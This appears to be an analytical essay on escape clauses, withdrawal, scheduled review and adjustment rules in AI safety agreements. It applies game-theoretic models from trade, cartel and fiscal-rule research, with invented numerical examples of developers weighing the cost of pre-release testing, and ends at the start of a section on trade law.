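# Escape clauses and scheduled review in AI safety agreements: what happens when the costs of compliance last

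## What escape, withdrawal, review and adjustment clauses do

In AI safety agreements, AI developers or states promise to do something costly, such as testing a model before release, or to forgo something profitable, such as training a model above a certain size. They make these promises without knowing what keeping them will cost. Negotiators of trade, currency and arms control agreements faced the same problem long before AI, and wrote several kinds of provision to deal with it. The best known, the escape clause, lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation under stated conditions while remaining in the agreement. Other provisions let a party leave the agreement or provide for changing the obligation for all parties.

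Suppose three developers agree to test every frontier model (a model at or near the limit of what current systems can do) before releasing it. The tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon. A round of tests takes three weeks and costs $5 million at signing, but two years later it takes four months and costs $60 million. One of the developers now has a model ready and does not want to pay. The figures are invented, but the situation is realistic enough. The developer's options depend on what the agreement contains.

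Under an escape clause, the developer could release this model after a shorter test and remain a party to the agreement. It would have to meet the clause's conditions, such as an auditor's finding that the tests now cost more than five times the original price. It would also have to accept the price of escape, which is whatever a party must pay, concede or undergo to use the clause. Here that might be a payment into a common testing fund or a limit on the number of customers. The full duty to test would apply again after a set period, such as six months.

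A withdrawal clause lets a party leave the agreement altogether, usually after a notice period. The developer would give the other two written notice and keep testing until the notice period ended. After that, neither side would owe the other anything, and the other two might well stop testing too.

A scheduled review is a meeting or assessment, on a date fixed in advance, at which the parties examine how the agreement is working and may change it. If the next review is ten months away, the developer pays for full tests until then and argues for a change at the review. Renegotiation means bargaining again to change the obligations. It can happen at a review, but the developer could also approach its rivals sooner. They could refuse to talk or ask for something in return.

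An adjustment rule is a procedure or formula, agreed in advance, that changes an obligation without a new treaty or contract. For example, the three could have agreed at the start that once a round of testing costs more than $20 million, only models trained with twice the computing power of the last tested model need the full tests. The duty would then lighten for all of them without a meeting. Under a sunset clause, the duty lapses on a set date unless the parties renew it, so the developer would keep testing until that date and vote against renewal.

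| Provision | Does the obligation return? | Who decides? | What does the party pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | Yes, in full, when the period ends | The party itself, if it meets the conditions; under some agreements an outside body must approve | The price of escape |
| Withdrawal clause | No, unless the party rejoins | The party alone | Full compliance during the notice period, then the loss of the others' promises |
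| Scheduled review | It never stopped; the parties may change it | The parties together, on the fixed date | Full compliance until the review |
| Renegotiation | The new obligation replaces the old one | The parties together, whenever they agree to bargain | Full compliance meanwhile, plus any concession the others demand |
| Adjustment rule | It continues at a new level | Nobody at the time: the parties chose the formula earlier | Usually nothing extra |
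| Sunset clause | Only if the parties renew it | The parties together, at expiry | Full compliance until expiry |

Real provisions don't fit the table neatly. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) gives examples from trade and currency agreements. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, lets a country protect an industry that suffers "serious injury", but the country must negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurts or face equivalent retaliation. Under the American law that implements this article, the president can grant protection for up to five years and may be able to extend it by three more, so "temporary" protection could last eight years. In the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country that wanted to move its rate by more than about 10 percent needed the approval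 of the International Monetary Fund, so it could not decide alone.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state cannot leave it at will. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the default rules from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state may leave such a treaty if all the parties consent, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A rise in testing costs would probably not qualify, because signatories could hardly claim they had not foreseen that more capable models would need more testing.

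A scheduled review and a sunset clause both bring the parties together on a known date, but they differ in what happens if the parties cannot agree. The obligation continues after a failed review, so a party that wants relief has to persuade the others. Under a sunset clause the obligation expires unless the parties renew it, so those that want to keep it have to do the persuading. Rosendorff and Milner think that sunset provisions and planned renegotiation burden states more than escape clauses do, and that states use them less for this reason, but their model does not test this opinion.

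Adjustment rules can tighten or loosen an agreement's limits. Finke discusses loosening in an agreement with a compute cap, which limits the computing power that may be used to train an AI model. He calls a condition that raises the cap when met a relaxation condition. The parties do not have to renegotiate at that point, but someone still has to establish that the condition has been met, which is trivial for a calendar date and hard for a condition such as "safety research has advanced far enough".

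### Which commitments exist

AI safety commitments currently take the form of company policies, joint pledges, domestic or regional law, and proposed treaties. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Joint pledges include the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities between the White House and several AI companies, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as voluntary. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, lists a California act in effect since January 2026, a New York act that takes effect in January 2027, and annual audits in Illinois from 2028, while the bills in Congress have yet to pass. No binding international limit on frontier AI appears to be in force as of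 early December 2026.

The closest candidate is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. Even in force, the convention would not cap anything. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its purpose as making the use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

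Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue in September. In November, the US Treasury secretary said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same month, several governments and AI companies endorsed the French-led Paris call for AI safety and security. The call is non-binding, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the United States nor China had signed it.

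Anything stronger is still a plan. Singapore's foreign minister has proposed a UN convention, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. The British prime minister hopes for a G20 "pact" in November 2027, according to a Politico analysis that the Greek site enikos.gr relays in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

### Why a party keeps a promise that nobody enforces

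Without a court or police force above them, states and rival companies keep an agreement only as long as they benefit from doing so. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party's future gains from keeping it exceed what that party would gain by breaking it now. The standard model for this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which also underlies Rosendorff and Milner's account of trade.

Two developers who each decide every year whether to test can face a prisoner's dilemma. If both test, each gets a benefit worth 3. If both skip the tests, each gets 1, because unsafe releases hurt the whole industry. If only one tests, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. In a single year, each does better by skipping the tests, whether or not the other tests, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

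Repeating the choice every year can give developers a reason to keep a promise to test. If each developer will test for as long as the other does, and will stop for good after a breach, then a developer that breaches gains 2 this year (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Whether the later losses outweigh the gain depends on discounting, the practice of counting a future gain for less than the same gain today. If a developer values each year's gain at 90 percent of the previous year's, the later losses add up to 18, far more than it gains by breaching, so it keeps its promise. If it values each year's gain at only half the previous year's, perhaps because it fears going out of business, the losses add up to 2, and it is indifferent between keeping its promise and breaking it.

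If the tests cost an extra 20 for just one year, breaking the promise is worth 22, which is more than 18, so even the patient developer breaks it. The agreement then collapses over a single bad year, although both sides would have gained from it in every later year. Escape clauses are meant for this situation, and formal models of them start from it.

The arithmetic holds only if there are later rounds and each side can see a breach. If a developer could win the race outright by skipping one round of tests, the threat that the other side would stop cooperating next year would not deter it.

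It also leaves out private information, meaning facts that the other parties cannot observe, such as a party's true cost of compliance. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, each government knows the political pressure it faces at home this year but not the pressure on the other government. In the testing case, the developer knows what its tests cost, but its rivals know only what it tells them. A developer that can afford its tests could claim hardship as convincingly as one that cannot. Rosendorff and Milner therefore argue that using an escape clause must carry a penalty, since parties would otherwise suspend their obligations all the time.

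Anthropic's recent delay of a training run shows how little outsiders may be able to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that nobody will see the new one. The post concedes that the company's stock-market prospectus mentioned the delay and that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so its author believes the schedule did change in some way. Evidence that is legally risky to falsify gives outsiders more to rely on, but the dates and the standard for resuming still come from the company.

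### Three courses a cost can take

In the example of the one bad year, the extra cost was temporary. Costs can also stay at the same level or grow, and the rest of the argument about escape clauses depends on which of these happens.

Anthropic's delay appears to be a temporary burden. The company put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how far the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Once training starts, the company stops losing time, though it may not regain the weeks it gave up.

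Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is transferring more than 100 others, according to UA.News in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company forgoes their capability work for as long as they stay in their new posts, so an escape clause that excused it for six months would leave it with much the same loss in the seventh.

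The cost of complying with a fixed compute cap, for example, can grow over time. As chips become cheaper and more plentiful, the training run that a signatory gives up gets larger each year. States outside the agreement also catch up. In Finke's main scenario for a withdrawal, a state that never signed and was far behind acquires enough chips to train at the cap. He also expects models to keep improving under a cap through better data and algorithms, which may ease some of the burden. But outsiders can make those improvements too, so they do not protect a signatory's lead.

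A party often cannot tell at the outset whether its costs will last. Anthropic's six-week delay is a minimum, and UA.News reports that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. A developer that invokes an escape clause for six months may likewise sincerely expect the expense to pass, then find at the end that it has not.

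## Why an escape clause works when high costs pass

Rosendorff and Milner's formal model shows how an escape clause can help an agreement survive a single year in which the cost of compliance is very high. In the model, two governments have promised each other low trade barriers. The political cost of keeping that promise varies because, in some years, domestic firms press their government much harder than usual for protection from imports.

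### How a voluntary penalty keeps the agreement alive

The two governments first bargain over a single number, the price of escape, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period a shock, such as a fall in world prices, a new production technology or a change in campaign finance rules, determines the pressure on each government. Neither government can foresee the pressure in later periods. Once the shock hits, each government chooses whether to keep its barriers low, raise them and pay the price, or raise them without paying.

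The government keeps its promise if raising barriers this period would gain it less than the price of using the clause. If it would gain more, it uses the clause, pays, and returns to low barriers in the next period, and the other government does not retaliate. A government that raises its barriers without paying loses the other's cooperation for good.

A government pays the penalty voluntarily, because a visible payment shows that it intends to return to compliance and because it would lose more if the agreement ended. The international institution therefore only has to check that the government has paid and tell the other side. The other side tolerates the lapse because it may want to use the clause itself one day, even though in the model it bears the loss for that period and does not receive the penalty.

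If the price of using the clause is very low, both governments use it often. The agreement survives, but the low barriers it was meant to secure become rare. The price also has a ceiling, the point at which a government would be equally happy to pay and stay or to leave for good. Above this ceiling, the clause has no effect. A government under severe pressure leaves, and since such pressure comes sooner or later, the agreement eventually breaks down unless the parties are very patient. The governments do best with a price high enough to discourage casual use but no higher than the ceiling.

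The parties agree on that price easily because they are identical in the model. Rosendorff and Milner acknowledge that real parties would differ, with a government that lobbies can easily capture wanting a low price and one that can absorb shocks wanting a high one, but they leave that bargaining for later work. A rich AI developer and a poor one would probably disagree in the same way.

The ceiling on the price of escape falls as parties care less about the future, so impatient parties need a lower price and will use the clause more. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that for any level of impatience, some price can sustain cooperation. But they count a period of paid escape as cooperation, which makes the result weaker than it sounds. A developer that paid a small fee every year and never tested anything would be cooperating in their sense.

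The model also depends on how long shocks last. Rosendorff and Milner assume that the pressure in each period is an independent draw from the same distribution, so a government that has a terrible year is no more likely than any other to have a terrible year next. They write that uncertainty has a lasting impact, but they mean that new shocks keep arriving, and each shock ends within a period. They add that correlated shocks would not change their central result, but this covers only shocks that hit both countries at once, such as a jump in the price of an input, and not shocks that carry over into the next period. A government in the model pays to use the escape clause because it expects ordinary years afterwards, and it could not expect them if the shock persisted.

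### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A and B are two AI developers that have agreed to test their models. In each period, each developer's compliance is worth 10 to the other. Complying normally costs A 4, but in a bad period it costs 14. Each period has an independent 0.1 chance of being bad. A discounts later gains by a factor of 0.7 per period. B's costs do not vary, and a breach by A ends the agreement.

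Suppose there is no escape clause and a bad period arrives. If A complies from now on, compliance in later periods will cost it an average of 5 a period (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14), leaving an average net gain of 5. Those later gains are worth 5 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) today, which is 5 × 2.33, or about 11.7. Compliance in the bad period costs 14, so A breaks the agreement. (If A plans to break it in some later bad period anyway, the future is worth slightly more to it, 12.1, but that is still less than 14.) The first bad period therefore ends an agreement that was good for both developers in nine periods out of ten.

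An escape clause could let A skip the tests in any period by paying B 10. A bad period would then cost A 10 instead of 14, its average gain would rise to 5.4, and its future gains would be worth 12.6. A would pay rather than comply because 10 is less than 14, and it would stay in the agreement because 10 is less than the 12.6 it would lose by leaving. B would lose nothing, since it would receive 10 in place of compliance worth 10.

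Other prices between 4 and about 12.1 would also work. Below 4, escape would cost A less than testing even in an ordinary period, so A would pay every time. Raising the price makes escape more expensive today and also makes the agreement worth less to A, since A expects to pay again. With a price of *p*, A's future gains are worth 2.33 × (6.4 − 0.1*p*), which is less than *p* once *p* exceeds about 12.1.

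| Price of escape | What A does in an ordinary period | What A does in a bad period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pays 3 instead of spending 4 on tests | Pays 3 | A stays but never tests |
| 10 | Tests | Pays 10, to keep future gains worth 12.6 | A tests in nine periods out of ten |
| 13 | Tests | Leaves, because its future gains are worth only 11.9 | The first bad period ends the agreement |

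Within that range, a price equal to B's loss is better than a lower one, because A then escapes only when testing costs it more than B would lose. In a bad period, A's tests cost 14 and are worth only 10 to B, so the two developers together are better off if A skips them. Lawyers call this an efficient breach. If A sometimes had a middling period in which tests cost 7, it would skip them at a price of 5, even though they are worth 10 to B. At a price of 10, it would run them.

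The range also depends on A's patience. If A's discount factor were below 0.4, perhaps because it feared that a rival would soon put it out of business, any price low enough for A to pay in a bad period would be too low to stop A from using the escape clause every period.

### Why a free escape clause is worthless

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, build their model around private information. As in the earlier model, two governments face political pressure that is independent from one period to the next. Other countries may well notice that a government is under pressure, but they cannot verify how strong that pressure is.

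Trade agreements usually set a ceiling on a tariff and let governments charge less. Bagwell and Staiger treat an escape clause as a second, higher ceiling for exceptional times. If a government can use the higher ceiling without consequence, it will always claim exceptional pressure, since it can still charge any lower tariff it likes. The lower ceiling then restrains nobody, and having two ceilings is no better than having the best single one. An AI agreement that required four months of testing, or one month for developers in hardship, would amount to a one-month rule if developers could declare hardship without consequence.

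A single looser rule is an alternative to an escape clause. Bagwell and Staiger find that somewhat impatient governments can sometimes save an agreement by setting a higher ceiling on protection for all periods. But they then have more protection than they need in ordinary times, just as developers with a permanent one-month rule would test too little in the years when they could manage four months.

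Bagwell and Staiger work out three ways to attach a cost to invoking the clause. One is a strict escape level, a higher tariff that a government must charge in full if it invokes the clause. A government under heavy pressure wants a tariff that high anyway. A government under light pressure prefers the ordinary ceiling, because the higher tariff would hurt its consumers more than it helped its firms. This is hard to adapt to AI testing, because a government can find a tariff too high, but a developer looking only at its own costs will rarely want to do more testing than required.

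A side payment is easier to carry over. The higher the tariff a government wants to charge, the more it pays its trading partner, so a false claim of hardship costs money. If the governments are patient enough, the right schedule of payments leads each of them to set the tariff that is best for the two together. The money goes to the other party, so it isn't wasted. The payment of 10 from A to B is a simple case.

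The remaining device is a waiting period before a government can use the clause again. A government that invents a hardship this year may then have no relief if it faces a real one next year. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which absorbed the earlier trade agreement in 1995, has such a rule. Under its *Agreement on Safeguards*, a government that has protected an industry must usually wait as long as the protection lasted, and at least two years, before protecting the same product again.

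Bagwell and Staiger prove that a waiting period can work when governments are patient and the escape ceiling is only slightly above the ordinary one. The second condition matters a great deal. Suppose A could suspend its whole duty to test for free, but then had to wait before doing so again. An honest A would save 14 in one period out of ten, or 1.4 a period on average, which is worth about 3.3 over the whole future. Lying in an ordinary period would save A 4 at once, so it would lie even if it could never use the clause again. A more patient developer, or one that had bad periods more often, might stay honest, but a waiting period alone is a weak defence against lying when the clause lifts an entire obligation.

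Parties can also demand proof. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models an agreement in which governments choose freely below a cap but must have their circumstances verified, at a cost, to exceed it. WTO rules work somewhat like this. Before raising a barrier, a government must normally investigate, let interested parties give evidence, show that imports are causing or threatening serious injury, and publish its reasoning. But the investigators work for the government that wants the relief, and firms can keep confidential figures out of the published report. Developers would want similar protection for commercial secrets. An outside auditor could check their testing bills fairly easily, but would find it much harder to check how much business they had lost because of a four-month delay.

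### What happened when the price changed

The trade record gives some support to the idea that parties respond to what they must give up to escape an obligation. Rosendorff and Milner compare the old escape clause with antidumping duties, which a country can impose, without compensating anyone, on goods sold at unfairly low prices. Countries invoked the escape clause about 3.2 times a year between 1985 and 1994, while they had used the antidumping clause more than two thousand times since 1970. Many also persuaded exporters to limit their own sales. These voluntary limits let the exporters charge higher prices, so the importing country in effect paid them.

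Trade negotiators then tried to bring countries back to the escape clause. They banned voluntary restraints and barred exporters from retaliating during the first three years of an escape-clause measure, provided that imports had risen in absolute terms and the measure followed WTO rules. Countries still rarely used the clause, which suggests that the threat of retaliation was not all that mattered. Bown (2002) counts only 20 uses in the first five years, or 4 a year, whereas countries imposed 333 definitive antidumping measures between 1995 and 1997 alone.

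This does not refute the model, which assumes there is only one way to escape. Real governments had another that was still cheaper or easier to use. Drafters of an AI agreement would have to look for similar alternatives. If a developer can call a new AI model a minor update of one it has already tested, it has no reason to pay for an escape.

### Whether the argument carries over to AI

A government can undo a tariff. WTO rules let it impose a provisional tariff for up to 200 days while it investigates, and it should refund the money if it finds no serious injury. A developer that skips its safety tests may not be able to reverse the effects in a comparable way. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model later, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot recall copies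 that people have downloaded.

In the trade models, a government that returns to the agreement faces the same choices as before. But a developer that escapes from a compute cap for six months comes back with a model that its rivals were not allowed to train. It can keep using that model after the cap applies again, which gives its rivals more reason to escape too. The parties could require it to delete the model or lock it away, but they would need a way to verify that it had kept no copy.

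Arms control may be a closer parallel than trade. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons had no clause for temporary suspension, although some allowed withdrawal after notice. They attribute this to leaders facing fewer domestic surprises over weapons than over trade, but they do not test that explanation. The treaties might also lack such a clause because the effects of a suspension are hard to reverse. A state that suspended a missile limit for a year could end the year with more missiles.

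The harm may also fall on people outside the agreement. The models include only the welfare of the two governments, and in the example A's payment fully compensates B. Suppose A's tests also protect the public, and this protection is worth 30 a period. Testing in a bad period then costs 14 and is worth 40, so skipping it is no longer efficient. The price would have to be 40 to cover all the harm, but A will leave the agreement rather than pay more than about 12.1, and whatever A does pay goes to B rather than to the public.

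Restricting the developer instead of charging it money would help a little. If the developer had to limit the number of customers or keep the model on its own servers until it finished the tests, it would lose revenue and the risk to the public would fall. But a developer that found the restriction too expensive would still leave the agreement.

The best reply to these objections is that the public may lose more if the agreement collapses. In the first bad period, A skips its tests whether or not there is a clause. Without a clause, A has broken the agreement and has no reason to test again, so the public loses 30 in every later period too. With a clause priced at 10, A starts testing again as soon as the bad period ends. The public loses 30 only in bad periods, an average of 3 per period.

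This reply is convincing only if A would have left without the clause. If tests in a bad period cost 11 instead of 14, A's future gains without a clause would be worth about 12.4, so it would stay and run the tests. With a clause priced at 10, A would escape instead, and the public would lose its protection even though the agreement would have survived anyway. A price of 12 avoids this, because A would test when tests cost 11 and escape when they cost 14. But a price so close to the ceiling leaves little room for error. If A's discount factor were 0.65 instead of 0.7, the ceiling would drop to about 10, and A would leave the agreement in the first bad period.

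So there is a case for a narrow escape clause in an AI agreement, with a price near the most that parties will pay to use it and limits on what they can suspend. A developer might be allowed to postpone a report, or shorten tests for a model that stays on its own servers, because it can still finish the work later. The case is much weaker for publishing untested weights or training above a compute cap. It is weakest where a single untested release could cause a catastrophe, since resuming the tests next year would not undo the harm. For those obligations, the parties might do better to allow no escape and accept that a developer in trouble could leave the agreement.

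## What changes when high costs last

In the worked example, A paid 10 to skip its tests in a bad period because it expected mostly ordinary periods afterwards. If high costs tend to persist, the case for the escape clause weakens in four steps:

1. A party pays the price of escape only if staying in the agreement is worth more to it than that price.
2. Most of the value of staying comes from ordinary periods, when compliance is cheap.
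3. If high costs persist, a party in a bad period expects the ordinary periods to come later, and it counts later gains for less.
4. The most it will pay therefore falls. Once that drops below the price in the agreement, the party leaves in its first bad period, just as it would have done without the clause.

This is an enforcement failure, and it would happen even if B could see A's costs perfectly. Lasting costs can also cause an information failure. When A claims hardship, B learns something about A that will probably still be true next period. B may treat A differently from then on, and A will consider that before claiming. The information failure can happen even if A is patient enough to pay.

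### How long a bad spell A can pay for

Suppose bad periods still make up a tenth of the total, but after a bad period the next is also bad with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.1 the periods are independent, as before. At *p* = 0.8 bad periods come in spells of five on average, with long ordinary stretches between them. The price of escape is 10 and A's discount factor is 0.7.

Let V be what A expects to gain from an ordinary period onwards, including that period. In a bad period A gains nothing at once, because the 10 it pays cancels the 10 that B's compliance is worth to it. All it has is the prospect of better times. Next period it will be in the same position with probability *p* and will have V with probability 1 − *p*. That prospect is worth *r*V today, where

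*r* = 0.7(1 − *p*) / (1 − 0.7*p*).

In an ordinary period A gains 6 at once. To keep bad periods at a tenth of the total, one must follow an ordinary period with probability (1 − *p*)/9. Solving for V gives 18/(0.9 + 0.1*r*), so A's future gains in a bad period are

18*r* / (0.9 + 0.1*r*).

| Chance that another bad period follows (*p*) | Average bad spell, in periods | A's future gains if the price is 10 | Highest price A will pay |
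|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| 0.52 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

A stops paying the price of 10 once *p* passes about 0.52, when a bad spell lasts about two periods on average. Bad periods are no more common than before, but they come closer together.

The parties could lower the price of using the clause. The last column falls slowly because a lower price also makes the rest of the spell cheaper for A. Even if its hardship were permanent, A would pay a little under 7 in every period rather than leave, and it would still test in ordinary periods, when tests cost only 4. A lower price can therefore save the agreement, but B would then receive 7 in place of compliance worth 10. A would also skip tests in a period when they cost 8, although they are worth more than that to B. When *p* is 0.8, the public would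 go without A's tests for an average of five periods in a row.

Patience makes a large difference. With a discount factor of 0.9, A keeps paying 10 until *p* reaches about 0.98, an average spell of 44 periods. A long spell therefore breaks the agreement only if it is long relative to the party's patience. The agreement may be more fragile than this suggests, because the example holds patience fixed. A developer facing years of high costs may start to doubt that it will survive them, and it then gives less weight to the ordinary periods afterwards.

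In theory, price-fixing cartels that face changing demand show a similar pattern. In *Collusion Over the Business Cycle*, Staiger finds that when growth tends to persist, the highest prices a cartel can sustain tend to fall in periods of slow growth and rise in periods of fast growth. These swings are larger when recessions are expected to last longer.

### What a claim of hardship gives away

If A's costs are independent from one period to the next, B puts the chance that A's next period will be bad at 10 percent, whether or not A has just claimed hardship. At *p* = 0.8, B puts that chance at about 2 percent after an ordinary period and 80 percent after a bad one. If B believes A's claim, it therefore expects that A's next period will probably be bad too.

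Suppose that A could run shorter tests, which would cost it 1 in an ordinary period and 5 in a bad one, and would be worth 6 to B instead of 10. B knows that a developer in lasting hardship will leave if the price is 10, so it may offer to let A run only the shorter tests from the next period on if A pays 10 now. If A really is in hardship, it accepts, because its future gains rise to almost 16. If B's own tests cost it 4, B also does better with this deal than by losing A.

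But A would also want this deal in an ordinary period. If it made a false claim, it would pay 10 instead of spending 4 on tests, so it would lose 6 today. It would then save 3 in each later ordinary period, and those savings together are worth nearly 7 today. The payment of 10 deterred false claims when a claim brought only one period of relief, but it doesn't when a claim also brings better terms afterwards. If costs were independent from one period to the next, B would have no reason to offer this deal, because A would pay the 10 anyway and would probably be back to normal in the next period.

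A could also have reasons to hide a real hardship. A rival that learns A's tests will be slow for years can plan its own releases around the delay, and A's customers and investors may leave. A might then prefer to cut its tests secretly, which is the kind of lapse an escape clause should expose.

### Cartels with lasting private costs

*Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008) analyses lasting private costs among firms that fix prices. The firms sell the same product in every period, and each knows only its own production cost. That cost follows a Markov process, meaning that the odds for the next period depend on the cost in this one. A firm with low costs today will probably have low costs tomorrow. The firms may announce their costs to one another, and everyone can see the prices they then charge.

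The cartel does best if it charges the most that customers will pay and leaves production to whichever firm has the lowest costs at the time, an outcome economists call the first best. But a firm with high costs can claim to have low ones to win the sales. To discourage this, the cartel can make any firm that claims low costs give up sales later.

This works well if costs are independent over time. In *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (2001), an earlier paper by the same two economists, the firm compensates its rival by letting it produce more in a period when both have the same cost. The cartel's total cost is then the same whichever firm produces, so this loses no efficiency, and sufficiently patient firms can reach the first best.

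If costs persist, a firm that won sales because its costs were low probably still has low costs when it must give up sales to repay its rival. Either production then moves to a higher-cost firm, or the rival waits a long time for repayment. With two possible cost levels, Athey and Bagwell find that firms can reach the first best if and only if they are patient enough relative to how persistent their costs are.

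Athey and Bagwell (2004), the working-paper version of *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, gives examples with two firms whose costs are either 1 or 2. In one example, a low-cost firm stays low-cost with probability 0.7 and a high-cost firm becomes low-cost with probability 0.5. A discount factor of 0.69 is enough for the first best. In another, each firm's cost repeats with probability 0.9, and the firms take turns, so a firm that wins extra sales in one period gives some up in the next. Their average cost would be 1.5 if they split the market equally and 1.25 at the first best. With a discount factor of 0.764, taking turns lowers it only to 1.494. With a discount factor of 0.854, a more flexible version lowers it to 1.41, but that version can't bring it below 1.37 however patient the firms are.

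If costs never change, the best scheme for patient firms is often a rigid rule under which they all charge the same price and take equal market shares, whatever their costs. Athey and Bagwell prove this for log-concave cost distributions, such as the uniform distribution. The intuition is that if an early claim of low costs settled market shares permanently, each firm would spend heavily to make its claim believable, for example by selling at very low prices at the start. That expense would use up what the cartel gained from sorting the firms by cost. A scheme that sorted them perfectly in every period would earn them no more profit than open competition.

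Athey and Bagwell (2008), in *Supplement to "Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks"*, show that a fully rigid rule is not necessarily best when customers buy less at higher prices. In that case, the cartel will probably do better by sorting firms into a few broad groups and treating those in each group alike.

Persistent costs also make the rigid rule harder to enforce. The firms whose costs repeat nine times out of ten need a discount factor of about 0.754 to sustain it. If costs in the same range never changed, firms would need about 0.857. A firm whose costs stay low is the most tempted to undercut the others, and it would lose less in the price war that followed.

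### From cartels to safety agreements

The cartel results give drafters of a safety agreement a reason to consider a rule without exceptions. If each claim of hardship reveals a lasting fact, and parties will make false claims to get better terms, then sorting honest claims from false ones may do more harm than good. Suppose that A and B both agreed to run only the shorter tests, in good times and bad. Each would gain 5 in an ordinary period instead of 6. In a bad period, the tests would cost A 5, which is less than the 6.4 or so that its future gains would be worth at *p* = 0.8, so A would stay and run them, and nobody would have to judge a claim. The loss looks small here because the invented numbers make the shorter tests a good bargain, and the public would get weaker tests in every period.

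A rigid rule is easier to bear in a cartel than in an AI safety agreement. In the model, customers will pay more than any firm's cost, so even the firm with the highest costs makes a profit in every period. Developers with a full duty to test have no such guarantee. In a bad period, developer A spends 14 on compliance and gets 10. A rule without exceptions has to be light enough for the developer in the worst position, or that developer will leave.

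Developers can also pay each other in cash, which the firms in Athey and Bagwell's model cannot do. A payment of 10 stops A from lying in an ordinary period, however long the bad spells last, provided that a claim gets A only that period's relief. If B could promise to keep the original terms whatever it learned, false claims would be much less of a problem.

Athey and Bagwell assume that each firm's costs are independent of the other firms' costs. They remark that cooperation may be easier when costs are correlated, because the cartel can penalise a firm whose report differs from its competitors' reports. This is encouraging for AI agreements, because if testing becomes more expensive for every developer at once, B can compare A's claim with its own bills. Athey and Bagwell also assume that a firm's actions don't affect its costs. But a developer can invest in cheaper tests, and it has less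 reason to do so if it expects lasting relief.

### A rule that later governments want to rewrite

B's wish to change the terms after a claim has a parallel in public finance. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, study a government that limits its own borrowing. The government plans sensibly for later years but always wants to spend too much in the current one. Only the government can observe how much extra spending the country needs, and a year of high need tends to be followed by another. A fiscal rule sets how much the government may spend and borrow for each level of need it reports.

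If spending needs are independent from year to year, the best rule is a plain debt limit, and the government does not want to change it later. If needs persist, the best rule depends on what happened in earlier years. It can set a lower debt limit for normal times and a higher one that the government may use by invoking an escape clause. Invoking the clause makes the following year's limits looser than anyone will want by then. The limits return to normal after a year of low need.

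Looser limits are an odd punishment, but persistence makes them work. A government that exaggerates its needs this year will probably have low needs next year too, so extra room to borrow would only lead it to overspend. A government with truly high needs will probably still have them next year and can put some of the extra room to use. The threat of looser limits therefore hurts a dishonest government more than an honest one.

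Once next year arrives, the threat has served its purpose, and the government would rather go back to sensible limits. If it can rewrite the rule every year, it knows in advance that it will do so, and the threat is no longer effective. Halac and Yared show that the best rule is then a single debt limit each year with no escape clause, the same for high and low needs as long as the two are not too far apart.

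AI developers should probably not copy the threat of looser limits. Looser limits punish the government because it wants to be disciplined in future, whereas a developer in a race might welcome them, and the public would bear the risk. Even for the government, Halac and Yared find that repeated loose years can lead to the maximum possible debt in the long run. But developers would face the same conflict over time. Once someone has made a claim, the parties will want to drop the terms that discourage false claims, and a scheduled review gives them a regular opportunity to do so.

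The government in this model always obeys whatever rule is in force. Halac and Yared (2019), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, drop that assumption, so only the threat of penalties makes the government comply. They find that the best rule lets the government break it in extreme need only if the available penalties are weak and such need is rare. Otherwise, the best rule is one the government will keep even in extreme need.

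### Lasting injury in trade law

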